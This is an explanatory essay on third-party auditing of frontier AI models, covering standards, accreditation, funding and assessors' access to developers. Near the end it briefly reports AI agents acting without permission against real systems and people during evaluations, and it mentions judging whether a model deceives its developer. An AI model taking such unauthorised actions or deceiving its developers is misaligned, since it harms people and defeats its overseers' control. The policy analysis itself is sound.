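The repeat checks used in Gujarat would work for only some AI assessments. Gujarat had a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, and a second engineer could measure the same chimney. An AI assessor could similarly rerun a test of hacking skills on the same version of a model with the same settings. But two assessors could read Anthropic's risk report and honestly disagree about the danger of misalignment, and there is no correct answer by which to adjust their pay. The regulator in Gujarat could also punish factories that broke the limit. The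 experiment therefore shows how to get honest results from an outside audit when there is already an agreed measurement and somebody enforces a limit.

### Standards first or audits first

Audit firms generally want standards before audits become widespread. Desai asks for minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of assessors' work. The British government takes a similar view. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* names quality, skills, access to information and innovation as the main challenges for the AI assurance market (assurance means checking that an AI system is trustworthy). The government's early steps focus on the assessors, with plans for a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills they need.

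Clear criteria also make it easier to act on a result. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy organisation, compares broad investigations with narrow tests. It says that assessing a system against a defined standard can be a highly compelling way to bring about specific actions, such as compulsory repairs or a refusal to let a product onto the market (CDT, 2025). METR's review is harder to use in this way. A regulator would learn a great deal about Anthropic from it, but would have no criterion to cite against the release of the company's next model.

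Others worry that an early standard would lock in a bad test. In its advice on outside evaluations, OpenAI notes that many earlier evaluations treated a model as a chatbot, giving it a question and judging the answer, but current models use tools and carry out long tasks. A standard that takes three years to write could easily have specified the older kind of test. OpenAI has an interest in flexibility because it would be subject to any strict standard, but the change it describes is real.

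CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that evaluations that measure what the assessor wants to measure are still notoriously difficult to construct, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. The first problem is scientific, so more committee meetings would not solve it. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's hiring law as an example of a law too narrow in scope to change much. To avoid these failures, lawmakers would have to decide whom the assessment should protect and what it has to cover before deciding who gets a licence to perform it.

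Brundage and colleagues have the same fear of a "checkbox exercise", but they also want accreditation for auditors. The two positions are consistent because a rule about who may assess need not prescribe a test. A government can require auditors to disclose their clients, have suitable expertise and publish the limits of their work, and still let them change the test every month. Such rules would carry little risk of becoming obsolete, far less than rules about metrics, because conflicts of interest in AI look much like those in accounting. California could start with the register and rules for auditors and leave the tests until later, though its working groups may decide otherwise.

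Accrediting auditors before there is an agreed test can make a company's weak framework look officially approved. Registration may also keep out good researchers who don't want to run an audit firm. Academics and journalists have found many of the known faults in AI systems without anyone's permission. A register that bars unregistered people from conducting an "AI audit" should define the term carefully enough to let this work continue.

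The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, supports letting practice, tools and evaluation science advance alongside longer-term standards. Its report on outside assessments distinguishes two types. In a confirmatory assessment, the outsider examines the developer's own tests, perhaps repeats them, and judges whether they support the conclusion. In a robustness assessment, the outsider tests the same claim with different methods. A written standard can specify most of a confirmatory assessment. But a robustness assessment is worth doing largely because the developer did not choose the method, so a standard that fixed the method in detail would defeat the purpose.

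Desai reports that the AI Underwriting Company and the American accountants' association, AICPA, now offer certification to AIUC-1, the company's standard for AI agents, together with SOC 2, an established examination of a firm's security controls. AIUC-1 includes technical tests that are repeated every quarter to keep up with changes to the agent. This is much more frequent than Illinois's yearly audit, but a supplier that updates its agent every two weeks will still release about six versions between tests. Customers can also use the certificate for a different purpose from a frontier audit. A company buying a customer service agent wants to know whether it leaks data or invents refunds. Evaluators can already write tests for those problems, but the tests would not reveal whether the underlying model could help to make a weapon.

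### Money, access and people

Frontier audits are hard to price because there have been few and their scope varies widely, but the companies concerned should be able to afford them. The European think tank interface argues that the cost of outside assessment is minimal for the handful of developers that spend millions or even billions on training. A $2 million audit would cost a company at Illinois's $500 million threshold 0.4% of its annual revenue. Smaller businesses that build products on these models usually have to accept the developer's terms and cannot demand certificates as a carmaker can from its suppliers. One good audit of the underlying model could serve thousands of these businesses, so testing the model is cheaper than testing every product.

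It is less clear who should pay. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the current landscape for such assessments unsustainable. Having developers pay assessors directly creates the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed. A compulsory levy on developers, paid into a common fund, would avoid that conflict and cost them about the same, but someone would need legal power to collect the money and good judgement about how to spend it.

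Many assessors also depend on developers for access. Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products, and that developers who grant more access usually do so through individual contracts. A developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the findings through these contracts, and an assessor who publishes a harsh report may not get another one. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from the AI safety group Redwood Research called this tension "pretty concerning", but said Redwood was mostly free of it because the group could survive losing its official relationships with developers. An assessor whose whole business is audits would not have that freedom unless the law guaranteed access. Illinois's access rules may help from 2028.

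Accreditation might protect assessors as well as screen them. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want legal protection for auditors and researchers who test systems in good faith. The Transparency Coalition relies more on reputation and notes that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts. But Andersen approved those accounts knowing that its reputation was at stake, and Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 because that risk had not been a sufficient deterrent.

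Accreditation alone cannot create assessors. The British government estimated in 2024 that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, including 84 specialists, but checking a bank's loan software requires different skills from judging whether a frontier model is deceiving its developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit firms subcontract or form consortia, so that one team can combine experts on model behaviour, computer security and company governance. This would widen a team's expertise, but many organisations would still compete for the few people who understand the most advanced models, including the developers, which can probably pay them more.

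Assessors of frontier models also need secure places to test them. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of AI agents that had acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. If a government laboratory that specialises in this work has trouble containing the models, a newly accredited audit firm may have more. Any specification for testing these models will have to include safeguards against harm from the test itself, such as a network with no route to the internet.
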